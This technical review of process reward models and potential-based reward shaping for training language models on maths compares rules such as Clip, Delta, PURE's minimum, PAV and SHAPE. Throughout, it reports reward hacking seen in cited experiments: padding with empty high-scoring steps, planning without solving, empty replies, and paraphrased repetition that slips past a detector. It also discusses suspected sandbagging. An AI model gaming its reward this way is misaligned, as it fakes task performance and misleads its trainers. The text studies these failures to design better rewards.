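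| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Plus raw PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 |
| Plus normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 |
| Plus normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Plus PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Training on the sum of the raw step scores made the model perform well below its starting point within one epoch. Its solutions grew longer, with more and more steps. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution opens with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), but contains no formula or numbers. It ends with steps consisting of an emoji (0.20), the word "ready" (0.12) and the word "nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42.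 At most 5 of that could have come from a correct answer, and no step can score above 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

The padding condition accounts for the fall in accuracy. With R = 5, adding a step that scores 0.97 raises the expected return even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by 19 percentage points, and six steps that score 0.9 add more to the return than a correct answer does. This PRM's scores also run from 0 to 1, which makes the problem worse because even a step with a very low score, such as the word "nothing" at 0.13, adds to the return.

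Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, delayed the fall by a few epochs. Gao and colleagues also tested two familiar remedies, a penalty for each step and division by the number of steps, by computing the returns of a worked solution that they had padded by hand. Under the per-step penalty, adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step in the middle still raised the return. Under either remedy, repeating the last sentence often enough did so too. The penalty is weak because subtracting *c* per step only changes the padding condition to *a* − *c* > R × δ, so an added step still raises the return if it scores well enough.

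### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes that put a ceiling on the total. In the formulas, sₖ is the PRM's score for step k.

*Clip* subtracts a threshold η from every score and then removes anything positive:

reward for step k = min(sₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold gets a reward of zero, and a step that scores below it gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. Padding a solution with extra steps can therefore no longer raise the total reward, and each extra step that scores below the threshold lowers it.

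*Delta* pays the difference between a step's score and the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the final-answer reward covers it:

- reward for step k = sₖ − sₖ₊₁, up to the third-to-last step
- reward for the second-to-last step = its own score
- reward for the last step = 0

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. Delta assigns them rewards of 0.5, −0.4, 0.8 and 0. Adding the rewards from each step to the end gives returns of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0, before the final-answer reward. The later scores cancel, so the return from each step before the last is that step's own score plus any reward for a correct answer. The step rewards for the whole solution therefore add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

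Progress rewards and Delta are easy to confuse because they subtract in opposite orders. A progress reward is the new value minus the old one, so a step is rewarded for improving the position. Delta is the current score minus the next one, so the first step in the example gets 0.5 because the step after it is worse. Used alone, Delta would perversely reward a step for being followed by a worse one. It works because the algorithm trains on returns, which sum the rewards from a step onward, and the subtraction cancels the later scores in that sum. The theorem on potentials in the next section concerns progress rewards.

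Delta bounds the total reward but leaves one incentive to add steps. The return from an intermediate step is its own score plus the final-answer part, while the return from the last step is the final-answer part alone. Where the model could finish, the update therefore favors another high-scoring step, as long as the answer will be just as good. The extra step doesn't raise the total from the start, because it lowers the previous step's reward by exactly its own score. But the policy gradient for a step leaves out rewards attached to earlier steps, so it doesn't include this reduction. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because clipped scores are never positive and the return from another step can't exceed the return from finishing. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training with Delta alone stayed stable for five epochs, so the incentive did no visible harm there.

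Both changes prevented the collapse but improved much less on the final-answer reward alone. Clip and Delta together gained 0.86 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and across all six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the difference ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. The gains were somewhat larger, between 0.4 and 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token. The chance that at least one of 16 samples was correct hardly changed. Gao and colleagues report no error bars, but the MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so an accuracy near 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of problems alone. The sampled scores improved on every model, which suggests a small real benefit, but getting it requires training and running a PRM.

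### Paying for the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the summing of step scores. Developers who use a PRM to rank finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score, reasoning that one wrong step spoils it. Training instead adds the scores together, so several high scores can make up for a wrong step. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well.

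Let step w be the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps. The return from step t is

- the lowest of the scores from step t to step n, if t comes no later than w
- 0, if t comes after w

The steps up to the worst one share the blame because they led to it. The later steps get nothing because they cannot change the minimum.

To get this result without rewriting the training algorithm, PURE transforms the scores before adding them:

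rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The fraction is a weight, and the weights in a solution sum to one. Lower scores get larger weights, and the temperature T controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the lowest score. As T approaches zero, the weight on the lowest-scoring step approaches one and the other weights approach zero, so the sum of the weighted scores approaches the lowest score.

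The steps in Solution B score +0.2 and −0.2. With T = 0.1, the value in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, their weights are 0.018 and 0.982. The transformed scores are +0.004 and −0.196, which sum to −0.193, close to the true minimum of −0.2. With T = 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and the sum is only −0.04. The approximation also leaves a little room for padding. At T = 0.1, about 55 restatements scoring +0.2 would cancel one step scoring −0.2, and the number needed grows exponentially with the gap between good and bad scores.

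A rollout from Cheng and colleagues shows the difference. The problem is to rotate a complex number, and the model wrote three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The calculation steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing the scores from each step onward gives a return of 2.54 at the first step and 0.82 at the third, so all the planning becomes more likely. At the fourth step the return is −0.17, although that step scored 0.90. The update therefore makes every calculation step less likely, including the correct ones, and teaches the model to plan without solving. With the transformed scores at T = 1, all nine returns are negative, from −0.14 at the first step to −0.32 at the fifth, which is the first wrong one. These figures leave out the baseline, which would shift them.

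Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared a final-answer reward, the PRM alone, and a mixture in which the PRM scored every problem and a random tenth of the problems also had a final-answer reward. The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and both setups that used it applied PURE's minimum rule. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

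| Model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. The mixture, which used a final-answer reward on a tenth of the problems, collapsed too. With the minimum score instead of the sum, the same setups remained stable for more than 200 steps. The runs that used the PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps as those with the final-answer reward to reach a given accuracy on MATH problems.

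The difference between sum and minimum is large and hard to dismiss, but the advantage over a final-answer reward is less certain. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which makes runs that later collapse look better than they are. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the mixture's five-point lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. Its lead on the other four benchmarks averages 0.6 points. On the other two models, the lead without AMC23 is larger, at about 3.5 points. The mixture also needed far more supervision than its 800 checked answers, because the PRM depended on a large collection of human step labels.

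Cheng and colleagues tried other temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B and report averages of 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at 1. The lowest temperature, which approximates the minimum most closely, therefore did no better than the others. The temperature test is supposed to use the mixture, but its five benchmark scores at T = 0.1 are identical to those of the PRM-only run in the main results, so one of the two rows may be mislabelled.

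### What the models still exploited

PURE's experiments produced three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause.

Adding up step rewards led the model to **plan without solving**. In one example, it answers a trigonometry problem with seven steps, each with a heading, that name useful identities and describe how to combine them, but it never substitutes any numbers.

The baseline led the model to **put everything in one step**. The trainers separated steps at blank lines, and in some runs they subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts from each step's reward. This average is subtracted more times from a solution with more steps, so if two solutions have the same total before the subtraction, the one with fewer steps ends up with the higher reward. The model therefore learned to stop writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline computed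 over tokens.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior with a different reward. Each correct step in a solution of K steps received 1/K, and the paper attributes the collapse into single steps to this division. But the division alone gives every fully correct solution a total of 1. The penalty for longer solutions appears when the algorithm subtracts the average over all steps in the group. Suppose a group has two correct solutions, one with one step and one with four. The step rewards are 1 and four times 0.25, so the average is 0.4. After the subtraction, the single-step solution has a total of +0.6, and the four-step solution has four times −0.15, or −0.6.

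**Writing nothing**, where the model answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response, came from the PRM. A PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless remark a high score even if the solution ends there. Tiwari and colleagues' model exploited the same weakness by promising to solve the problem and then stopping. Using the minimum step reward doesn't prevent this, since a solution with one harmless step has no weak step. In PURE's PRM-only training, the failure began at about training step 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every such run. Including checked answers in the training mixture prevented it.

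PURE's results support the claim that using the minimum removes one kind of reward hacking and postpones another. Pan and colleagues make a broader claim in their survey, that the minimum suppresses reward hacking because high-scoring steps can no longer compensate for a wrong one. Reward hacking also depends on the scorer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that a PRM trained on the PRM800K labels was prone to rapid reward hacking. With a PRM they trained on the same solutions without labels, hacking was less frequent and tended to be less severe, but still occurred.

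An earlier experiment had worse results with the minimum. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and gave it a reward at the last token equal to the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. The average and the minimum lowered accuracy. The maximum worked best on GSM8K, but every version lowered accuracy on MATH. This is weak evidence against PURE, because the model could barely solve the problems (accuracy in two side experiments was between 0.5% and 2.6%) and the reward came at the end instead of at the worst step. But it shows that taking the minimum is not enough to make a PRM useful.

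### Sum, mean, clipped sum and minimum compared

The pens example shows what each rule leaves out. The scorer again gives +0.2 to each step it accepts and −0.2 to each step it rejects, and a correct answer adds 1. The Clip threshold is 0.2. The last column is B with three restatements inserted before its wrong last step.

| Rule | A, sound | B, slips at the end | C, right by luck | D, A with restatements | B with restatements |
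| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Clipped sum | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Minimum | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The sum gives no reward for finishing. It is the only one of the four that ranks D above A, and it gives the padded version of B, which has the wrong answer, the same score as C.

The mean removes the benefit of padding a perfect solution, but it doesn't reward fixing a mistake any more than diluting it. Adding three restatements to B raises its mean from 0 to 0.12 without fixing the mistake. Rahman and colleagues saw a trained model do this when they based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps that their PRM marked correct and 60% on its verdict on the whole solution. The model raised the fraction by splitting simple operations into many small, correct steps. This reward did worst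 of the four they compared, behind one that used only the overall verdict. *rePIRL* (2026) still uses the mean instead of the sum when training its scorer, to limit reward hacking.

The clipped sum gives no reward for a good step. B's correct first line earns 0, the same as a restatement or an empty page, and B as a whole earns less than an empty page would. On problems that the model rarely solves, the clipped sum therefore encourages it to stop early again. A threshold η that is too high also penalizes sound but difficult steps, while one that is too low leaves wrong steps unpenalized.

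With the minimum, correcting a wrong step raises the reward only if that step alone has the lowest score. C has two wrong steps, and correcting one of them would leave its minimum at −0.2. The minimum also gives no credit for a correction made within the solution. A solution that contains "3×12=34", corrects the product to 36 and then reaches 31 by sound arithmetic earns 0.8, the same as C, which leaves its errors uncorrected. The clipped sum would give the corrected solution 0.6 and C 0.2.

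The mean, the clipped sum and the minimum all leave A and D tied. They give harmless padding no reward, but they don't penalize it either. Scoring A higher would require an explicit reward for brevity, which a later section covers. One of PURE's runs shows why a tie may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture with the step rewards doubled. Until step 360, no response that the answer checker accepted was highly repetitive. At step 361, a few accepted responses were both long and highly repetitive. They earned the full final-answer reward, and the step rewards did not penalize them. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed. Withholding the final-answer reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program could not detect.

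## Rewards for progress towards the answer

A trainer can also avoid rewarding padding by basing each step's reward on the change in the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer, rather than on the chance itself. This *progress reward* is the chance after the step minus the chance before it. Restating the question doesn't change the chance, so D's three restatements each get a reward of zero. A mistake gets a negative reward equal to the drop in the chance.

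In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that rewards of this general form leave the best behavior unchanged, so they cannot make padding the best strategy. Some methods use progress rewards to make training less noisy. Others depart from the theorem's conditions, so the reward does change what the model learns.

### The potential-shaping theorem

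A *potential* Φ attaches a number to each partial solution. It can be an estimated chance of success, a scorer's opinion or an arbitrary number. When a step takes the solution from state s to state s′, the trainer adds to the ordinary reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the return already uses. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, restate the result for tasks that end, with the condition that the potential of the end state is zero.

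Without discounting, the proof is a cancellation. Let a solution pass through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the bare problem and sₙ the finished solution. The added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ(sₙ) is zero, the total reward of every solution changes by −Φ(s₀). All solutions to a problem start from the same s₀, so they all lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. A policy's expected total is an average over solutions, so the ranking of policies stays the same too. With a discount, the factors of γ line up so that the same terms cancel.

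In the pens example, let the potential be 0.75 for the problem alone, 0.9 after the step 3×12=36, 0.25 after the step 3×12=34, and 0 for any finished solution. D's restatements come before its last line.

| Solution | Progress rewards | Final-answer reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, sound | +0.15, −0.9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, slips at the end | +0.15, −0.9 | 0 | −0.75 |
| C, right by luck | −0.5, −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
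| D, A with restatements | +0.15, 0, 0, 0, −0.9 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each total is the final-answer reward minus 0.75. Padding no longer raises D's total, but C still ties with A because the theorem preserves the final-answer reward's ranking of solutions, even where that ranking is bad.

The potential of a finished solution is set to zero so that the last step subtracts whatever potential the solution had built up. This is why A's last line receives −0.9 even though it is correct. If the trainer instead used a PRM's score as the potential of a finished solution, the total reward would include that score, and the model could earn reward by ending on text that the PRM scores highly. A wrong solution with a final score of 1 would tie with a right one that scored 0. The same subtraction is needed for solutions that hit the length limit. Without it, the model can gain reward by reaching a promising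 position and rambling until it is cut off.

Progress rewards can safely skip the repayment when the potential is a chance of success, and many do. A finished solution then naturally gets a potential of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the total contains the final-answer reward twice, minus a constant. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policies are best.

### Why shaping acts as a baseline

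The same cancellation works from the middle of a solution. Counting from step t onward, the added rewards sum to −Φ(sₜ₋₁), so the shaped return is

old return from step t − Φ(sₜ₋₁)

The potential of the text before step t is already fixed when the model chooses step t, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. If the algorithm trains on full returns, potential shaping therefore preserves the average direction of every update as well as the best policy, however inaccurate the potential is.

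The potential can change the variance. After 3×12=34, for example, the model succeeds a quarter of the time. The average squared weight on the next step, a rough measure of noise, is 0.25 without a potential, 0.19 with an accurate potential of 0.25, and 0.61 with an overconfident potential of 0.9. A good potential is thus close to the model's own chance of success, which PPO's value model is already trained to predict. A trainer who has an accurate value model therefore gains almost nothing from adding progress rewards in this form.

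### Measuring progress with a second model

Automatically labelled PRMs had improved on final-answer rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning, which Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) attributed in *Rewarding Progress* to what those PRMs measured. They instead trained a scorer, the *process advantage verifier* (PAV), to predict the progress of a different model, which they call the *prover*.

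The method needs two quantities for each step. Q is the chance that the model in training reaches the right answer after taking the step. A is the change in the prover's chance, that is, the prover's success rate when it continues from after the step minus its rate from before. The step's *effective reward* is

Q + αA

where α sets the weight of progress. During training, Q doesn't need a separate scorer, because the final-answer reward of the sampled solution is an unbiased estimate of it.

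Setlur and colleagues motivate the sum with an example from *beam search*, a method that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another, from a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20. If the first solution started out far enough ahead, a search that ranks by Q alone keeps the step that did harm. Suppose the two solutions stood at 0.60 and 0.30. The new values of Q are 0.55 and 0.50, so the first wins. With α = 0.5, the effective rewards are 0.525 and 0.60, and the second wins. (For simplicity, one model here supplies both Q and A.)

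The example explains the benefit of progress rewards in search better than their benefit in training. Beam search compares steps taken from different positions, so without progress rewards a step can score higher just because it started from a better position. In policy-gradient training, the comparison is between steps that could follow the same text, and a baseline already removes the effect of the starting position.

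In training, the choice of prover does the work. If the prover is the model itself, A equals Q − V, where V is the chance of success before the step. The effective reward becomes

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

On average, adding the model's own advantages leaves the update pointing in the same direction as with the final-answer reward alone, because V is a baseline and 1 + α is a constant multiplier.

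A different prover helps only if its chance of success depends on which step the model takes. A very weak prover fails whichever step the model takes, and a very strong one succeeds, so A is close to zero for both. In the pens example, a strong prover would correct 3×12=34 and still reach 31. The trade-off is easy to calculate for a *best-of-K* prover, which samples K solutions from the model and succeeds if any of them is right, assuming that a perfect checker picks out a correct solution. Its chance of success follows the formula for the "any succeeds" rule, 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after one possible step and 30% of the time after another.

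| K | Prover's chance after the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A moderate K doubles the contrast between the steps, while a large K erases it. When Setlur and colleagues used these provers for search with Gemma 2B, one of Google's open models, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. A weaker model can help a stronger one for the same reason. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter version than the larger model itself.

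A prover can distinguish clearly between steps and still rate the wrong ones higher. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises with the variance of A across the model's possible steps and falls when the prover's advantages conflict with the model's own. They call a prover that does well on both measures *complementary*. The proof assumes exact values for every step and a separate adjustable probability for every step in every state, so the bound can guide the choice of prover but isn't guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

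### Crediting only the next change

A prover's chance of success is a potential, and A is the change in that potential, so by the theorem, adding A to the rewards should leave the best policy unchanged, whichever prover is used. Yet PAVs are supposed to change what the model learns. The way the trainer assigns credit explains this apparent conflict.

In ordinary shaping, a step's return includes its own progress reward and all the later ones, and the later rewards cancel its own. In the PAV update, each step receives only its own progress reward. Setlur and colleagues derive this update from an objective that treats the states visited by the previous version of the model as fixed. The objective therefore leaves out a step's effect on later states and on the progress made from them.

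In the pens example, suppose the prover's chance of success is 0.5 from the bare problem, 0.8 after 3×12=36 and 0.2 after 3×12=34, and is set to zero for finished solutions. Under ordinary shaping, B's first line gets α(0.3 − 0.8) and C's first line gets α(−0.3 − 0.2). Both equal −0.5α, so the shaping doesn't distinguish the correct line from the wrong one. With only the immediate term, B's line gets +0.3α and C's gets −0.3α. At α = 5, the value that worked best for the smaller model in Setlur and colleagues' training runs, B's correct first line has an effective reward of 1.5 despite the wrong final answer, and C's wrong first line has 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 despite the right one.

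A final-answer reward doesn't give this credit, but adding it means the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The update favors a step over an alternative whenever α times its advantage for the prover exceeds its disadvantage for the model. Suppose a clever substitution lowers the model's chance of reaching the correct answer by 0.2, because the model can't carry it out. With α = 5, the update still favors the substitution if it raises the prover's chance by more than 0.04. This is why the prover's ranking of steps must not conflict too much with the model's.

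### What the training runs found

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 9B on MATH with a plain policy gradient. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on worked solutions and then on its own correct solutions. They trained each PAV on more than 300,000 partial solutions, estimating each one's chance of success from about 20 continuations.

Adding the PAV's progress term raised accuracy over the starting checkpoints by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 for the 9B model. Both also beat models trained on the final-answer reward alone by more than 6 points, and matched their accuracy in about a sixth as many training steps. The 2B model solved more problems than the one trained on final answers alone, within any number of attempts up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on final answers did worse than the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning,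 perhaps because its samples had become too similar.

These gains are large compared with those in earlier sections, but the saving in training steps excludes the sampling needed to build the PAV. Its labels took about 6 million continuations, 20 for each of 300,000 partial solutions. The 2B reinforcement learning run sampled about 320,000 solutions, in 10,000 updates on batches of 32. Although continuations are shorter than whole solutions, a trainer who used the PAV for only one run would have generated far more samples to build it than for reinforcement learning.

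The source of the gains is also uncertain. Setlur and colleagues attribute them to exploration, since the model gets credit for promising steps even in solutions that fail. But the best prover for both models was the fine-tuned 2B model, and in the 2B run this was an earlier version of the model being trained. At the start of that run, the prover's advantages must have been close to the model's own, which in theory add nothing on average. The prover's advantages would still reduce noise, because a trained scorer's estimate of a step varies less than the result of one sampled solution. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from less noisy credit and how much from better exploration. They also used responses of at most 512 tokens, a small fraction of what current reasoning models write.

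### SHAPE and the cost of long steps

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, use progress to shorten solutions as well as to improve them. They cut each solution into segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, they make the model stop reasoning and answer within 16 tokens. They repeat this several times and use the fraction of correct answers as the potential. This measures the model's chance of answering correctly right away, which can differ from its chance if it kept reasoning. In PAV terms, the prover is the same model, made to answer immediately.

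The advantage of segment k is

Aₖ = R + α × [γₖ × Φ(after) − Φ(before)]

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3. The discount γₖ depends on the segment's length. It starts at 1 for very short segments and falls in a straight line to a floor of 0.9 at a chosen reference length. Rearranging the bracket shows the effect:

γₖ × Φ(after) − Φ(before) = [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] − (1 − γₖ) × Φ(after)

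The first part is ordinary progress. The second is a penalty that grows with the segment's length and with how close the model already is to an answer, so long exploration is penalized only lightly while the model is far from one. Suppose the potential in the pens example is 0.875 after the correct product, and the model then writes a restatement of the full reference length. The potential doesn't change, so the bracket is 0.7875 − 0.875 = −0.0875, and the restatement's advantage is about 0.026 lower than it would be without the shaping term. This penalty is small, but it applies to D's padding, which the mean, the clipped sum and the minimum don't penalize.

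Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee is lost when the discount varies with length. The guarantee would not apply even with γₖ fixed at 1, because each segment gets only its own change in potential. They instead prove that a correct solution always has a higher total reward than an incorrect one if α is below 0.5. A similar bound holds for the advantages of single segments. The bracketed term lies between −1 and 1, so with α = 0.3 a segment has an advantage of at least 0.7 in a correct solution and at most 0.3 in an incorrect one.

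The table compares SHAPE with GRPO and an earlier progress method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), on average accuracy (%) and solution length in tokens across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 (6,111 tokens) | 51.9 (4,632) | 54.7 (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6 (5,416) | 57.1 (4,238) | 59.4 (3,765) |
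| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 (9,650) | 74.2 (8,295) | 77.5 (7,404) |

SHAPE scored about 3 points higher than GRPO and shortened solutions by 23–32%. Training with eight segments per solution took 17% more compute than training with one.

Ai and colleagues describe MRT as giving each segment a reward of R + α × [R − Φ(before)]. The bracketed term is the sum of all the progress still to come when the potential of a finished solution is its correctness. The reward equals (1 + α)R − αΦ(before), which is a larger final-answer reward with a baseline, so one would expect it to teach the same thing as the final-answer reward. On two of the three models, MRT's accuracy is within 0.2 points of GRPO's. But MRT also shortened solutions by 14–24%, which this argument doesn't explain.

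Ai and colleagues suspect that MRT encourages *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately gets into a bad position to earn a larger bonus for recovering. They found that the share of segments that lowered the potential rose in spikes late in MRT training, while it declined steadily under SHAPE. But something other than sandbagging probably caused the spikes, because MRT's formula gives a segment that lowers the potential none of the bonus that later segments earn for the recovery, and so creates no incentive to sandbag.

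The length-dependent discount isn't responsible for most of the shortening either. With a fixed discount of 0.9, solutions on AIME 2024 and 2025 were 13% and 22% longer than with the length-dependent one, but still about a fifth shorter than GRPO's. Ai and colleagues did not compare SHAPE with GRPO plus a simple length penalty, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortening requires potentials.

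A harsher discount can penalize progress. If the floor is below 0.875, a long segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 gets a negative shaping term. Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed with a floor of 0.7, and call this mathematically inevitable. That seems too strong, since they report no collapse at 0.8, which is also below the threshold, and the final-answer reward still outweighs the penalty. The result does show that the model will cut its reasoning short when the penalty for length is large enough.

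### Progress in the likelihood of the answer

A trainer can estimate progress from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which takes less computation than sampling continuations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, feed the model its own solution up to step k, followed by the correct answer, and record the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, ℓₖ. This requires one pass through the model for each step and no trained scorer. In a timing test on a 3-billion-parameter model, it lengthened training by about 7%.

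They don't reward every rise in ℓ, because a model could then lower the likelihood and raise it again for repeated rewards. Step k earns only the amount by which it beats the previous record:

gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

These gains add up to the highest likelihood reached at any point minus the likelihood before the first step. A restatement that doesn't raise the likelihood above its previous high earns nothing. Suppose the model gives the answer 31 a probability of 0.2 at the start of Solution B, 0.7 after 3×12=36 and 0.05 after the slip. The logs of these probabilities are −1.61, −0.36 and −3.00. The first line earns 1.25 and the slip earns 0, so B keeps the full 1.25 even though the probability ends lower than it started. Ordinary progress rewards would have summed to −1.39, but here a separate reward for the final answer has to supply the penalty.

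The method, called Stepwise Marginal Information Gain (MIG), measures steps but doesn't credit them individually. It adds up each solution's gains, normalises the sums across the group and assigns the result to all of that solution's reasoning tokens. The likelihood before the first step is the same for every rollout of a problem, so subtracting the group's mean removes it, and the method in effect compares the highest likelihood that each solution reached. Wang and colleagues tested a variant that credited particular steps with their gains, and it did slightly worse, averaging 64.4% against 64.9% on four text benchmarks.

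Training with MIG, the final-answer reward and some imitation of the model's own correct solutions beat GRPO on all eight tasks in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained and tested on the same dataset. The gains ranged from 2.2 points on GSM8K to 11 on two sets of science questions. When training and test data differed, the average score on text problems rose from 63.9% to 65.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70.8% to 73.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With MIG but no final-answer reward, the smaller model scored 63.0%, less than with the final-answer reward alone. Removing the imitation term made little difference on text problems, but on problems with images it lowered the smaller model's score from 59.0% to 53.0%, below the 54.2% from the final-answer reward alone. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

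The likelihood of the answer can also rise without valid reasoning towards it. Once C has written 34−3=31, the number 31 is in the text and its likelihood presumably jumps, so the two wrong lines receive a reward. Wang and colleagues concede that an invalid step can receive credit this way.

### Which conditions fail in practice

Wang and colleagues show that each MIG gain is a change in potential if the state includes the record so far, but state that this does not make their full objective policy-invariant. Feng and colleagues also limit their claims about TACO, which trains a model to write code that crops or transforms an image before it answers a question. Several of the theorem's conditions fail in TACO.

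TACO asks the model for a quick answer before the tool runs and another after it has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the tool call is the second score minus the first, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns +2. Feng and colleagues present this as a change in potential with γ = 1 and cite the theorem in support. They call the theorem a "soundness argument" and not a guarantee for the whole method, because they apply the reward to whole solutions under GRPO's group normalisation instead of to single steps, and because the quick answers only approximate the value of a state.

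Group normalisation matters because the theorem applies only when the shaping rewards and the original reward are on a fixed common scale. TACO divides each by its own standard deviation within the group, so the weight of tool value relative to correct answers depends on which other solutions the model sampled.

Applying the reward to whole solutions causes a different problem. A rollout whose quick answer was wrong before the tool call and right after it has a tool value of +2, while one that was right both times has a tool value of 0. TACO spreads the normalised value over the whole solution, so the reasoning before the tool call gets more of this credit when it led to a wrong quick answer than when it led to a right one. Complete shaping would have cancelled this effect by also rewarding progress before the tool call. TACO reduces the effect by giving the tool value a weight of 0.15, against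 1 for the final-answer advantage. It also drops the tool-value term when the call made the answer worse. This is another departure from the theorem, because the cancellation needs the negative terms as well as the positive ones.

Subtracting the two quick scores still improved results. TACO with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 67.5% when Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the scores instead of the difference. With the sum, the model learned to write its answer early in the reasoning, where both quick answers could copy it. With the difference, the scores for a copied answer cancel out. The accuracy of the version trained on the sum rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues do not claim that subtraction reduces variance, and they note that the difference between two noisy scores can be noisier than a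 single outcome.

### Finer credit without an added reward

The alternative is to reward only the final answer and estimate each step's contribution more precisely. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) does this by replacing PPO's value model with sampling. It samples continuations from the current model at intermediate points and averages their final-answer rewards. A step's advantage is the average after the step minus the average before it.

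For Solution B this gives +0.15 and −0.9, as PPO does with λ at 0 and an accurate value model. The +0.15 is the same number as a progress reward, but a progress reward is added to the final-answer reward, while VinePPO uses the number in place of the sampled return minus a baseline. The two are equal on average, because the chance of success after a step is the expected final-answer reward, so the replacement reduces noise without changing the objective. After the line 3×12=36, the result of one solution has a variance of 0.09, while the average of eight continuations has a variance of about 0.011. VinePPO also avoids the errors of a value model and has no learned scorer to exploit, but the trainer has to generate continuations at every scored point of every rollout.

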